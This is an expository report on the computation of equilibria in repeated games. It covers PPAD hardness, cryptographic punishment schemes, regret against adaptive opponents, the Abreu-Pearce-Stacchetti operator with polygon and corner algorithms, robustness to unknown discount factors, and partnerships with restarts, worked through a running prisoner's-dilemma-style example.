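Threats can't deter the kibitzer, because it can always secure 0 and no equilibrium gives it more. Row and Column can hold it to 0 only by playing an equilibrium of their one-round game in every round, which in the example game means always playing DD. If Row and Column had hundreds of actions each, any equilibrium of the three-player repeated game would still contain an equilibrium of their one-round game, and finding one is PPAD-complete.

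The disagreement point in a kibitzer game is (0, 0, 0), so the difficulty doesn't come from computing punishments. The players may have nothing to gain from cooperating in these games, but Borgs and colleagues note that the designer can fix this by letting each player reduce all its opponents' payoffs by a small amount without lowering its own. This lowers the security values, so payoffs of 0 give everyone a strict gain, and the argument still works if the amount is small enough.

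Approximate equilibria are just as hard to find, even when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. If a program produces strategies from which no player can gain much by deviating, we can use them to find an approximate equilibrium of the original one-round game. We play the strategies against a kibitzer that always makes its best suggestion, and before each round we check whether Row's and Column's probabilities form such an equilibrium. If the discount factor is δ, a run of about 1/(1 − δ) rounds finds one at least half the time, because otherwise the kibitzer would earn more than an approximate equilibrium allows.

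The same reduction works for any number of players. The converse is easy, because repeating a one-round equilibrium forever is always an equilibrium of the repeated game. With three or more players, the folk theorem still guarantees many equilibria, but it provides no general shortcut to finding one. Faster methods, such as the random sampling described earlier, remain possible for particular games.

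Borgs and colleagues also show that, unless PPAD is easy, every efficient learning algorithm has some games with three or more players in which a player can do better by abandoning it while the others keep using it. Many learning algorithms are no-regret, which means that in the long run they do at least as well on average as the best single action would have done against the opponents' actual moves. If an efficient algorithm were always a best reply when everyone else used it, a computer could find an equilibrium of any repeated game by running copies of the algorithm against each other. With three or more players, that would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. The argument sets no limit on how long the better strategy would take to compute.

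### Punishers with a shared secret

Much of this difficulty disappears if the punishers can coordinate their random choices. A program can then treat them as one player whose actions are their joint actions. It chooses a probability x(a) for each joint action a and makes v as small as possible subject to

Σₐ x(a) u(a, b) ≤ v for every action b of the victim,

where u(a, b) is the victim's payoff and the probabilities add up to 1. The unknowns no longer multiply each other, so this is a linear program. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that correlated punishment makes finding an equilibrium easy again with three or more players.

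In the colouring game, coordinated punishers can hold the victim to 1/n on every graph by both picking the same random node and painting it red, so they don't need a valid colouring. Against a kibitzer, Row and Column can use a coarse correlated equilibrium of their one-round game instead of a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, both players follow a shared signal, and neither can gain by committing in advance to a fixed action instead. That condition rules out any profitable suggestion by the kibitzer, and a linear program can find such an equilibrium.

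Coordination also changes which targets are fair. In the coin game, it lowers the victim's security value from 3/4 to 1/2, so more arrangements become enforceable. Any rule that measures gains from the disagreement point will then tend to favour the other two players.

The punishers still need shared randomness that the victim can't observe. If the game doesn't provide it, they have to create it while the victim watches every move they make.

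### Agreeing on a secret in public

*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) solves this problem with public-key encryption. Each player generates a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner of the private key can read it. The players have no separate channel for messages, so they encode messages in their moves. Each player divides its actions into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. In the example game, a player could send the bits 0110 by playing C, D, D, C.

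The strategy has three stages:

1. **Cooperate.** The players follow a fixed schedule that gives everyone at least its security value, apart from a small rounding error.
2. **Exchange keys.** If someone deviates, each of the other players generates a pair of keys and broadcasts the public one. One of them picks a random number, the seed, and sends it to each fellow punisher in encrypted form. The deviator sees all the moves but can't work out the seed.
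3. **Punish.** The punishers put the seed and the round number into a pseudorandom function, a formula whose output no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. All of them get the same output, which they use to choose a joint action from the correlated punishment. They continue forever.

To prove that the punishment works, Halpern and colleagues start with ideal punishers who share truly random numbers. The deviator can't beat its security value against them. They then replace the random numbers with pseudorandom ones. If this raised the deviator's payoff noticeably, anyone could tell the two kinds of number apart by averaging the payoff over many runs of the game. Finally, they let the deviator see the encrypted seed. If this raised its payoff, its strategy could be used to break the encryption.

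Halpern and colleagues base the schedule on a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, which a linear program can find. Their proof requires only that the schedule give every player at least its security value, so the players could aim for a fair target instead. With three players, another linear program finds the mixture of joint actions that maximizes the smallest gain.

The method works only if the players are very patient, because the deviator goes unpunished while the others exchange keys. With three players, and keys and encrypted messages that are each 2,048 bits long, the exchange takes 4,096 rounds. If the deviator can gain 3 points per round, its total discounted gain could reach about 12,300 × (1 − δ). Keeping this below 0.01 requires a discount factor of about 0.9999992, which corresponds to a game that lasts more than a million rounds on average. That is plausible for programs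 that trade thousands of times a day, but not for countries that share a river.

### Temporary punishments and fresh keys

Punishing forever may hurt the punishers, so Halpern and colleagues also construct a subgame-perfect version. The punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds, after which everyone returns to the point in the schedule where the deviation happened. Unlike in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, nobody punishes a player who fails to punish. The punishment is so short compared with the players' patience that a punisher could gain only a negligible amount by not carrying it out. The equilibrium is therefore approximate, and a player who cared about even tiny gains might still prefer not to punish.

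Encryption creates a further problem. Once a player has broadcast its public key, there exists a program that happens to contain the matching private key. Nobody can find that program efficiently, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium has to withstand every efficient program after every history, including that one. Halpern and colleagues therefore have the players generate new keys for each punishment phase, so that a deviator who happens to have the right key can exploit only one phase.

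The strategies also have to work whatever the players' memories contain. For example, if a punisher has lost the seed, it plays a default action until the phase ends.

### Why both theorems hold

Halpern and colleagues accept that Borgs and colleagues' proof is correct. Their own result rests on different premises:

| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations that count | Any strategy | Strategies that an efficient program can carry out |
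| What players can use | The public history of moves | The public history and a private memory |
| Unproved assumption | PPAD has no efficient general method | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| Conclusion | No efficient method finds an approximate equilibrium in every game | An efficient method finds one |

Both results cover discounted games with very patient players and allow a small error, so these features don't explain the disagreement.

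Both of the first two premises have to change, because the punishers need a secret that they can remember and their victim can't work out. Deviators with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and predict every punishment. If players had no private memory, their probabilities in each round would depend only on public information, so the kibitzer could compute them by running the players' own programs and then easily find its best suggestion.

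Halpern and colleagues' premises are more realistic for computer programs. Programs have memory, and a profitable deviation matters little if no feasible program could find it. Their assumption about encryption is standard, though stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, public-key encryption would be impossible, but PPAD problems would be easy, so the hardness result would fail too. The hardness result would stand without this way round it if PPAD problems were hard but secure public-key encryption didn't exist.

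The guarantee also applies only to sequences of ever larger games, and only once the games are large enough, so it doesn't establish that the strategy is safe in a particular small game. It requires a fixed number of players, or a game in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Halpern and colleagues credit Olivier Gossner with a similar strategy for three players who don't discount future payoffs. Gossner showed that such equilibria exist but didn't study how hard they are to compute.

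### Learning against opponents who respond

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) returns to learning algorithms and changes the definition of regret. Ordinary regret assumes that the opponents would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Suppose Row and Column both play tit-for-tat in the example game, starting with C and then copying each other's last move. Row gets 4 in every round. Against Column's actual moves, which were all C, Row would have got 7 in every round by always playing D, so its ordinary regret grows by 3 per round. But if Row had always played D, Column would have responded with D, and Row would have got 7 once and 1 in each later round.

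Liu and colleagues' measure, repeated policy regret, accounts for these responses. It compares a player's result with the best it could have achieved by playing differently, if the opponents had kept their strategies and reacted to the new moves. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players in the example game have no regret. Ordinary no-regret learning would lead both of them to play D.

No algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. An opponent might punish the learner forever for a bad first move, and the learner would discover this too late. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret requires both the opponents and the alternative strategies in the comparison to have imperfect memory. The alternatives must also not change too quickly.

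Liu and colleagues require the influence of older moves to fade exponentially. Limiting players' memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because a player can use its own moves to carry information forward. This requirement rules out long coded messages like those Halpern and colleagues' punishers send.

Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that computes an approximate subgame-perfect coarse correlated equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with any number of players. It assumes that players remember a fixed number of rounds and play every action with at least some minimum probability. After T iterations the error is at most of order T^(−2/7), so reducing it by a factor of ten can take about 3,200 times as many iterations. The algorithm also has to distinguish every history that players can remember, which means a billion histories for three players with ten actions each and a memory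 of three rounds.

This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a coarse correlated equilibrium, which relies on a shared signal, is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. A player that has seen the signal's advice for a round may still prefer to do something else. Liu and colleagues show that players would reach an approximate subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium if they had low enough regret of a related kind, which measures how much a player could gain by changing its play in one round at a time. They don't yet have an algorithm that gets this regret low enough, and the kibitzer construction is a reason to doubt that a fast one exists for every game with three or more players.

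Their experiments use only two players. In the stag hunt, both players get 1 if they hunt a stag together and 0.5 if they both hunt hares, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets only 0.1. Hunting a stag together and both hunting hares are each equilibria of a single round. Over 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, learners that minimised the one-round-at-a-time version of regret tended towards the better equilibrium. The stag hunt is an easier test than the example game because once both players expect a stag hunt, neither has a reason to deviate, so no punishment is needed.

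## Finding every equilibrium payoff when players are impatient

Littman and Stone's algorithm can target almost any enforceable payoff because it assumes that the players are fully patient. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) points out that this assumption doesn't always hold. If the discount factor δ is the probability that the same players will meet again, a designer usually can't change it. A program then has to take δ as given and compute which payoffs the players can sustain.

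### How much patience a target needs

If any deviation leads to DD forever, the threshold for CC in every round is a δ of 0.5, as in the first section. The egalitarian schedule, three rounds of CC followed by two of CD, requires more patience. The CD rounds look like the weak point, since Row gets nothing in them, but Row could get only 1 by deviating there, and a δ of about 0.53 is enough to prevent it. The harder case is the last CC round, when Row can take 7 instead of 4 and has its two worst rounds just ahead. Row cooperates if

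4(1 − δ)(1 + δ³ + δ⁴)/(1 − δ⁵) ≥ 7 − 6δ.

The left side is the discounted value of receiving 4, 0, 0, 4, 4 repeatedly, and the right side is the discounted value of receiving 7 once and then 1 in every later round. The condition holds when δ is at least about 0.79.

Spreading out the CD rounds lowers the threshold to about 0.76. The order CC, CC, CD, CC, CD has the same average payoffs as the original order, but Row never faces two CD rounds in a row. If δ is the chance of another round, the game must last at least two rounds on average to sustain CC forever, 4.1 to sustain the spread-out schedule, and 4.7 to sustain the original order.

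People also cooperate more when another round is more likely, though the change is less sharp than these thresholds suggest. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma against robots that they knew would punish any defection forever. First-round cooperation rose with the continuation probability but was higher overall than theory predicts. Some people cooperated at first and defected later, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon.

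### A payoff today and a promise for tomorrow

Checking schedules one at a time can't show that a target is unachievable, because some other schedule might work. In 1990 Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published a method that finds all the equilibrium payoffs at once. It treats every equilibrium as a joint action today plus a continuation, meaning the payoffs the players can expect from tomorrow onwards.

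Take a set W of payoffs that might be available as continuations. A joint action a and a continuation w from W generate the payoffs

v = (1 − δ)g(a) + δw,

where g(a) is what a pays today. The continuation also has to deter deviation. If hᵢ(a) is the most that player i could add to today's payoff by deviating, and pᵢ is player i's lowest payoff anywhere in W, then each player needs

δ(wᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ (1 − δ)hᵢ(a).

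The operator B turns W into the set of all payoffs generated in this way and all mixtures of them. The mixtures come from a public lottery, such as a coin toss that both players see before a round.

If every payoff in W can be generated from W itself, W is self-generating, and all its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs. The players can split each payoff into a current action and a continuation payoff in W, then repeat the split every round, and no one ever gains by deviating. The punishments also come from W, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. To find the largest self-generating set, a program starts with a set known to contain every equilibrium payoff and applies B repeatedly. Each pass removes payoffs that rely on continuation payoffs the players cannot sustain in equilibrium.

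### One pass at two levels of patience

This example uses δ = 0.6 and starts with the enforceable payoffs of the example game, whose corners are (1, 1), (1, 2.75), (4, 2) and (5.5, 1). The lowest payoff in this set is 1 for each player. In a CC round, Row can gain 3 by deviating, so its continuation payoff must be at least 1 + 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 3. Column can gain 1, so it needs at least 5/3. The table gives these minimums for each joint action and the corners of the region that action generates.

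| Today | Minimum continuation (Row, Column) | Corners of the payoffs generated |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 5/3 | (3.4, 1.8), (3.4, 2.15), (4, 2), (4.3, 1.8) |
| CD | 5/3, 1 | (1, 1.8), (1, 2.75), (2.4, 2.4), (3.3, 1.8) |
| DC | 1, 5/3 | (3.4, 1), (3.4, 1.65), (5.2, 1.2), (5.5, 1) |
| DD | 1, 1 | (1, 1), (1, 2.05), (2.8, 1.6), (3.7, 1) |

The four regions and their mixtures fill exactly the set that the pass began with, so at a δ of 0.6 every enforceable payoff is an equilibrium payoff. This includes (5.5, 1), where alternating between CC and DC fails under any discounting. To get this payoff, the players start with DC and then hold a lottery, with a 2/3 chance of CC forever and a 1/3 chance of starting again from DC. Column's continuation payoff is 5/3, just enough to make up for getting nothing today.

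At a δ of 0.4 the first pass already removes CC. Row would need a continuation of at least 5.5 and Column at least 2.5, and no feasible payoffs provide both. The set that comes out has corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.75), (1.6, 2.6) and (5, 1), and further passes shrink it to a triangle. Repeating the calculation for other values of δ gives three cases:

| Discount factor | Corners of the equilibrium payoffs | Egalitarian target | Nash target |
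|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | (1, 1) only | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0.39 to just under 0.5 | (1, 1), (1, 2.57), (4.67, 1) | (2.1, 2.1) | (2.83, 1.79) |
| 0.5 or more | (1, 1), (1, 2.75), (4, 2), (5.5, 1) | (2.4, 2.4) | (4, 2) |

In the middle case, the players can't sustain mutual cooperation but can still take turns defecting. To reach the egalitarian target of (2.1, 2.1), they use lotteries that produce DC in 30% of rounds and CD in the rest.

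Because the target jumps between cases, a small change in the game can move it a long way. When δ is exactly 0.5, cutting Column's payoff from CC from 2 to 1.9 would rule out CC altogether and lower the egalitarian target from (2.4, 2.4) to (2.1, 2.1). Berg and Kärki (2018), in *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*, calculated how patient players must be to reach every enforceable payoff in symmetric games with two actions each. In many of these games the critical discount factor is not very high, but they also found jumps of this kind.

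In larger games, impatience can also weaken punishments. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2014) solves a game between two competing firms with three output levels each. At a δ of 0.4, the first firm's worst equilibrium payoff is about 0.43, although its security value is 0. A bargaining rule that measures gains from the security values would therefore rely on a threat that nobody could credibly carry out. More patience doesn't always make punishments harsher. In a similar game, Berg found that the worst punishment does not change in a single direction as δ rises from 0.29 to 0.31.

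### Fair at the start or fair throughout

The operator finds that (2.4, 2.4) is available from a δ of 0.5, while the regular schedule needs at least 0.76. The operator's threshold is lower because it allows schedules that become unequal after the first few rounds. At a δ of 0.6, for example, playing CD once and then CC forever is worth exactly 2.4 to each player. But Column receives all its compensation in the first round, and from then on Row gets 4 per round and Column 2, so the two players' payoffs are equal only when measured from the first round.

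*Refundable Deposits* (2026) notes that continuations can be far from a target even when the value of the whole sequence equals it exactly. It proves that, if players are patient enough, any target that pays each player more than the available punishments can be hit exactly by a sequence whose continuations all stay within half of the smallest player's gain over those punishments. For (2.4, 2.4), where each player gains 1.4, that means within 0.7. This needs no lottery. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) also uses no lottery, and its approach makes it easy to compute a discount factor that is high enough for a given target.

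In the example game, a running balance is enough. Let x be the discounted payoff that Row should receive from this round onwards, starting at 2.4:

1. If x is at least 7 − 6δ, which is what Row could get by deviating from CC, play CC and change x to (x − 4(1 − δ))/δ.
2. Otherwise, play CD and change x to x/δ.

When δ is 0.7, the sequence begins CD, CC, CC, CC, CD, CC, CC, CD. Row's balance stays between about 2.29 and 4, so Row always has enough future payoff at stake to stick to the arrangement. This works at a lower discount factor than the regular schedule because Row takes a bad round only when its balance is high enough. When δ is 0.8, the balance stays between 1.75 and 2.75, within the 0.7 margin. More patience lets the players keep the arrangement close to fair in later rounds as well as at the start.

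### Polygons from outside and inside

Games with hundreds of joint actions require an efficient way to store and update the sets. *Computing Supergame Equilibria* (Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin, 2003) describes each set by how far it extends in a fixed list of directions. For each direction and each joint action, the method solves a linear program for the continuation that pushes today's payoffs as far as possible in that direction without making deviation worthwhile. The largest result over all joint actions gives the new position of that side of the polygon.

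The polygon always contains the true set, but it can be too large. With only eight directions, the polygon around the example game's enforceable payoffs would have a corner at (3.75, 2.75), which no mixture of joint actions can produce. Abreu and Sannikov estimate that for a round set of radius R, the error with L directions is about Rπ²/(2L²). For a radius of 3, the error is about 0.003 with 72 directions, and reducing it to 0.00001 takes more than 1,000.

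Coleman and Sargent demonstrate the method with 64 directions and a δ of 0.75 on a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 3. The first polygon is far too large, so early passes rely on punishments that are not part of any equilibrium. The worst payoff is 2.71 after 10 passes, 2.98 after 20, and within a millionth of 3 after 60.

Payoffs outside an outer polygon can't be equilibrium payoffs, but some payoffs inside it may not be either. To find an inner polygon, Judd and colleagues shrink the final outer polygon by 2% or 3% and check whether B, rounded down instead of up, returns a set that contains the shrunken polygon. If it does, the shrunken polygon is self-generating and every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff. The true set lies between the two polygons, so the distance between them bounds the error. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* uses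 the same kind of check for games with several states.

The inner test can fail even when the outer polygon is accurate. Abreu and Sannikov give an example in which the equilibrium payoffs form a thin triangle with corners at (0, 0), (490, 440) and (440, 490). Shrinking the triangle by 2% makes some promises too small, and one pass of the operator doesn't recover the whole shrunken triangle. They therefore apply the operator several times and combine the resulting sets. If the combined set covers the shrunken triangle, all the payoffs in it are equilibrium payoffs. In their example this took 31 passes and less than a tenth of a second.

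### Following only the corners

Abreu and Sannikov's algorithm drops the fixed directions and tracks the set's corners instead, but B can create more corners on every pass. In the pass at a δ of 0.6, the four joint actions generated sixteen points, only four of which were corners of the final set. Abreu and Sannikov proved that most of these points can never affect the final set.

Suppose that v is a corner of the equilibrium set, generated by the joint action a and the continuation w, and that both players strictly prefer not to deviate. If w differs from v, the program can move w slightly towards v without giving either player a reason to deviate. The new continuation generates an equilibrium payoff slightly beyond v, on the side away from w. v then lies between two other equilibrium payoffs, so it can't be a corner. Therefore, at any corner, either v and w both equal g(a), which means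 that the players repeat a forever, or the continuation leaves at least one player exactly indifferent about deviating.

On a graph, Row is indifferent along a vertical line and Column along a horizontal one. Each line crosses the edge of a convex set at no more than two points, so a joint action can generate at most four corners. Four would require the lines to meet outside the set, and this can't happen:

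- Today's payoffs, g(a), must lie below and to the left of the point where the lines meet. Otherwise at most one player's constraint matters, and the joint action generates at most two corners.
- Let A be the lowest equilibrium payoff on the vertical line. Playing a today with A as the continuation generates another equilibrium payoff, to the left of that line.
- The segment from this new payoff to the set's leftmost point on the horizontal line passes below A. But everything on the segment belongs to the set, which contradicts the choice of A.

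The lines therefore meet inside the set or on its edge, and at most three corners remain. The example game has even fewer candidates when δ is 0.6. CC and DD can both be repeated forever, and each generates one point. CD and DC each have one player who needs an incentive, and each generates two points.

Working with so few points saves a lot of time. Abreu and Sannikov tested both methods with δ = 0.8 on a game between two firms with 15 output levels each, or 225 joint actions. Their algorithm took 0.34 seconds and 8 passes, while the polygon method, with 72 directions, took 6 minutes 51 seconds and 48 passes. At the highest precision, the times were 1.09 seconds and 32 minutes 16 seconds. The two programs were written in different languages, so the ratio of more than 1,000 to 1 is only a rough guide, but language alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

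The corner method also shows how to play, because it gives the joint action for each corner and the lottery over other corners that follows that action. Once the program has identified which constraints bind, it can often solve for the corners exactly, as formulas in the game's payoffs. A designer can then see how a target would move if a payoff changed.

Both methods cover only strategies in which players never randomise privately, which is a serious restriction in contests. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium of this kind at any discount factor, so the sets shrink until they are empty.

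### Games with states, and games with three players

*Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) extends the corner method to games that move between states and never restart. Each state has its own set of equilibrium payoffs, and continuation payoffs depend on which states today's actions may lead to. If every player strictly prefers not to deviate in a state, the algorithm assumes that the players repeat the same action whenever they return to it, and finds the payoffs by solving linear equations. If a player is indifferent between deviating and not, the algorithm uses its current estimate of the continuation payoffs and improves that estimate on the next pass.

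*Supplement to "Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring"* (2020) works through a prisoner's dilemma with a poor state and a rich one, using a discount factor δ of 2/3. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 in the poor state and 3 in the rich one. The players stay in their current state with probability 1/3 if they choose the same action and 1/2 if they don't. If both always cooperate, the game is worth 19/11 to each player starting from the poor state and 25/11 starting from the rich one. The program solved the game in 0.37 seconds.

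The most efficient way to favour one player is to let that player defect in the rich state. When the players choose different actions, they are more likely to stay in their current state, which helps them in the rich state and hurts them in the poor one. A program that chose its target using only the payoffs of each round would miss this.

With three players, the number of corners is no longer limited. The payoffs at which a player is indifferent now form a plane instead of a line, and a plane can cut a solid along a polygon with any number of corners. Abreu and colleagues construct a game with a δ of 1/2 in which the set of equilibrium payoffs has infinitely many corners. Only four joint actions can occur in equilibrium. One gives every player 4, and each of the others gives two players 8 and the third 0. Each pass of the method adds twelve corners, which converge to limits such as (5.62,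 6.62, 3). No finite list of corners can be exact, but the corners soon become so close together that the error doesn't matter in practice.

Abreu and colleagues therefore return to polygons for three players, but let the program add useful directions and drop redundant ones. They tested it on a game with two states in which each player can pay 3 to give everyone 2. The program took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 38 seconds for their version of the fixed-direction method. In three runs out of five, it found exactly the nine faces of the true set, and in the other two it used one more.

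Another example has three people with uncertain incomes who can help one another voluntarily. This game took 68 seconds to solve. In a variant, players 2 and 3 sign a contract to share their incomes and act together. The contract raises the lowest joint payoff the pair can receive from about 0.81 to 1.04, so losing player 1's help becomes a weaker punishment. The players can no longer sustain as much voluntary help, and the best outcomes available are worse than without the contract. Making some members of a group safer can thus shrink the set of targets the whole group can choose from.

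### When players see only a noisy signal

So far, each player has seen exactly what the other did. With imperfect public monitoring, both see only a signal, such as a market price, that depends partly on chance. The operator still works, but it must assign a continuation to each signal, and a player considering a deviation has to weigh how it would change the probability of each signal.

Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, applies an algorithm for finding equilibrium payoffs to a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players see a public signal instead of each other's actions, and the signal is good with probability 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if neither does. When the discount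 factor δ is 0.8 or below, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection. If the players could see each other's actions, a δ of 1/3 would be enough for mutual cooperation.

Defecting gains 1 but makes a good signal only 1/6 less likely. To deter defection, each player's continuation payoff must be at least 6(1 − δ)/δ higher after a good signal than after a bad one. But a bad signal appears a third of the time even when both cooperate. If bad signals lower both players' future payoffs, the expected loss cancels the entire gain from cooperating, however patient they are. The players do better when only one of them cooperates in each round. A good signal can then shift future payoffs from the defector to the cooperator without reducing the total, but their payoffs can total at most 2 per round instead of 4.

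Computing the set is slow because the number of corners grows on every pass. At a δ of 0.9, Karabegovic's program took about 64 hours for 17 passes. An option that smooths the outline by removing minor corners cut this to about 10 minutes, and the program converged on the 44th pass. Without smoothing, the result is an upper bound on the set of equilibrium payoffs. Smoothing may lose some equilibrium payoffs, because removing corners shrinks a convex set. The program handles two players with up to three actions each, and runs efficiently with up to four signals.

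*Test-then-Punish* (2026) instead relaxes the definition of equilibrium, requiring strategies to be nearly optimal only after histories that are likely to occur.

### Not knowing how patient the partner is

All these algorithms take δ as an input, but an agent may not know how patient its partner is. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for strategies that remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. They name the idea after David Blackwell, who applied it to single-person decisions in 1962.

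In the example game, an agent can meet this standard with little sacrifice. The schedule CC, CC, CD, CC, CD, with DD forever after a deviation, is an equilibrium for every δ above about 0.76. Playing CD once and then CC forever is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, but its fairness depends on δ. Both players get 2.4 when δ is 0.6, but Row gets 3.6 and Column gets 2.1 when δ is 0.9. An agent that knows only that its partner is fairly patient should therefore prefer the first schedule.

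Random punishments are harder to make robust to changes in the discount factor. If Column punishes Row by tossing a coin between C and D, Column gets 1 point less today when the coin picks C. Row could compensate Column later for having played C, but the compensation has to make Column exactly indifferent between C and D. Column's continuation payoff must therefore rise by (1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.67 at a δ of 0.6 and 0.11 at 0.9, so each discount factor requires a different compensation.

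Cavounidis and colleagues prove that, under any scheme that works over a whole range of discount factors, players can randomise only between actions that give them the same payoff today. A player who randomises between two actions must value them equally. The difference in value is a sum of terms in 1, δ, δ² and so on. If that sum is zero over a whole range of discount factors, every term must be zero, including the first, which is the difference in today's payoffs.

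This rule limits how hard players can punish. In one of Cavounidis and colleagues' examples, a player's security value is 1/2, but punishers who follow the rule can hold the player's payoff down only to 3/4, or to 1 if they don't randomise at all. With security values adjusted for the rule, a version of the folk theorem still holds, provided the players' payoffs can vary independently. The rule doesn't weaken punishment in this report's example game, because the harshest punishments there don't involve chance.

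Noise tightens the restriction. If players see only public signals and have no public lottery, then in almost every game a robust equilibrium can use only fixed actions and one-round equilibria. In a noisy prisoner's dilemma that Cavounidis and colleagues analyse, finely tuned randomising would raise the best equal payoffs for very patient players only from 1 each to about 1.04. But if each player receives a private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, the only robust equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. To cooperate under those conditions, an agent would need either a record that both players can see or precise knowledge of how patient its partner is.

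## When a partner can leave and start again

Every punishment described so far requires the deviator to stay with its partner, but in a large anonymous market it may leave. Suppose many Row players and many Column players meet in pairs, and anyone can leave after any round for a new partner who knows nothing of their past. If every pair plays CC from the start, a Row player can switch to D, collect 7, leave, and repeat this with the next partner. It then averages 7 instead of 4, because no partner gets a chance to retaliate.

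Berker and Conitzer introduced a model of this problem in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*. All pairs follow the same agreed sequence of joint actions. If one player departs from it, the other leaves, and both begin the sequence again with new partners. Players have no reputations, so the only penalty is starting over. Berker and Conitzer studied symmetric games in which partners always play the same action. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) removed both restrictions in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*. In their main version, players keep their roles, so a row player who starts over is always matched with another column player.

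The model assumes that a player leaves a partner who deviates. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), simulated agents learned on their own to leave partners who defect, a rule called Out-for-Tat.

### Paying in advance

A sequence is stable if no player can gain by deviating or leaving in any round. Checking a single deviation is enough, because a player who starts over faces the same choices as before.

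For very patient players, the test is simple. Let t be a player's average payoff from the target schedule, and let m be the most it could get in the current round. The player's accumulated cost is the total amount by which its payoffs in earlier rounds with this partner fell short of t. Fleischmann and colleagues prove that a sequence is stable exactly when, in every round and for both players,

accumulated cost > m − t.

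Neither player has given up any payoff before the first round, so that round must not let either player get t or more. If the target is CC forever, this rules out starting with CC or DC, where Row could get 7. It also rules out CD, where Column could get 3 without deviating and then leave, so the sequence has to start with DD.

One round of DD isn't quite enough to deter Row. If Row defects in the second round of every partnership, it gets 1, 7, 1, 7, ..., which averages 4, the same as cooperating. With any discounting, Row prefers to deviate because it gets the 7 right away and the 1 later. If each partnership starts with two rounds of DD, deviating in the third gives Row an average of (1 + 1 + 7)/3 = 3 and Column (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 5/3. Both are less than what they get from CC, so DD, DD, and then CC forever is stable.

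Researchers call the low-payoff opening a hazing period or a trust-building phase. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, remark that partners build trust by staying together, not by defecting.

The opening is a punishment phase that every player goes through in advance. If a player gets v in each opening round whether it deviates or follows the opening, as with DD, the opening needs more than (m − t)/(t − v) rounds. Littman and Stone's algorithm uses the same formula for the length of a punishment, but there a length equal to (m − t)/(t − v) is enough. Players who cooperate under Littman and Stone's strategies never experience the punishment, while here they go through the opening with every new partner. If outside events break up 5% of pairs after each round, repeating the opening lowers Row's average payoff from 4 to about 3.71 and Column's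 from 2 to about 1.90.

Impatient players need longer openings. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, derive a condition that, applied to Row and Column separately, comes to the same thing for both:

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ > 1,

where n is the number of opening rounds of DD. Two rounds require a δ above about 0.62, and three require about 0.54. However long the opening, δ must be above 0.5, which is also the threshold for sustaining CC by threatening DD forever.

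### An example with three actions

Mutual defection isn't always the cheapest way to fill the opening. Fleischmann and colleagues use a symmetric game with two cooperative actions, C1 and C2:

| | C1 | C2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | 8, 8 | 0, 8 | 0, 17 |
| **C2** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 11 |
| **D** | 17, 0 | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their sequence is DD, then C2C2, then C1C1 forever. A player who always deviates in the second round gets 1 and then 11, an average of 6. Waiting until the third round gives 1, 2 and 17, an average of about 6.67. Both averages are below the 8 per round that a player eventually gets by staying. Later deviations bring the average closer to 8, but it never reaches 8 because the first two rounds fall 13 short of 8 per round (7 in DD and 6 in C2C2), and deviating from C1C1 gains only 9.

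Neither opening round would work alone. After a single DD, a player could alternate between payoffs of 1 and 17, averaging 9. If the sequence began with C2C2, a player could collect 11 from every new partner. Two rounds of DD would be stable but would lose 14 in payoff. Replacing the second DD with C2C2 loses slightly less, and the players can do this because the first DD has already made starting over unattractive.

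The players can do better still by taking turns, which the next section examines. From the third round on, one plays C1 while the other plays D, swapping roles each round. Each player alternates between getting 0 and 17, averaging 8.5 instead of 8. A player who takes the first 17 and leaves averages only 6.67. A player whose turn it is to get 0 could get 1 by playing D, but would then have to go through the opening again.

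### Targets that survive restarts

Fleischmann and colleagues show that a target is achievable if there is a joint action where neither player can get its target payoff in that round, even by deviating. Repeating that joint action for long enough gives a stable opening. If every joint action lets at least one player get more than its target payoff, no opening works.

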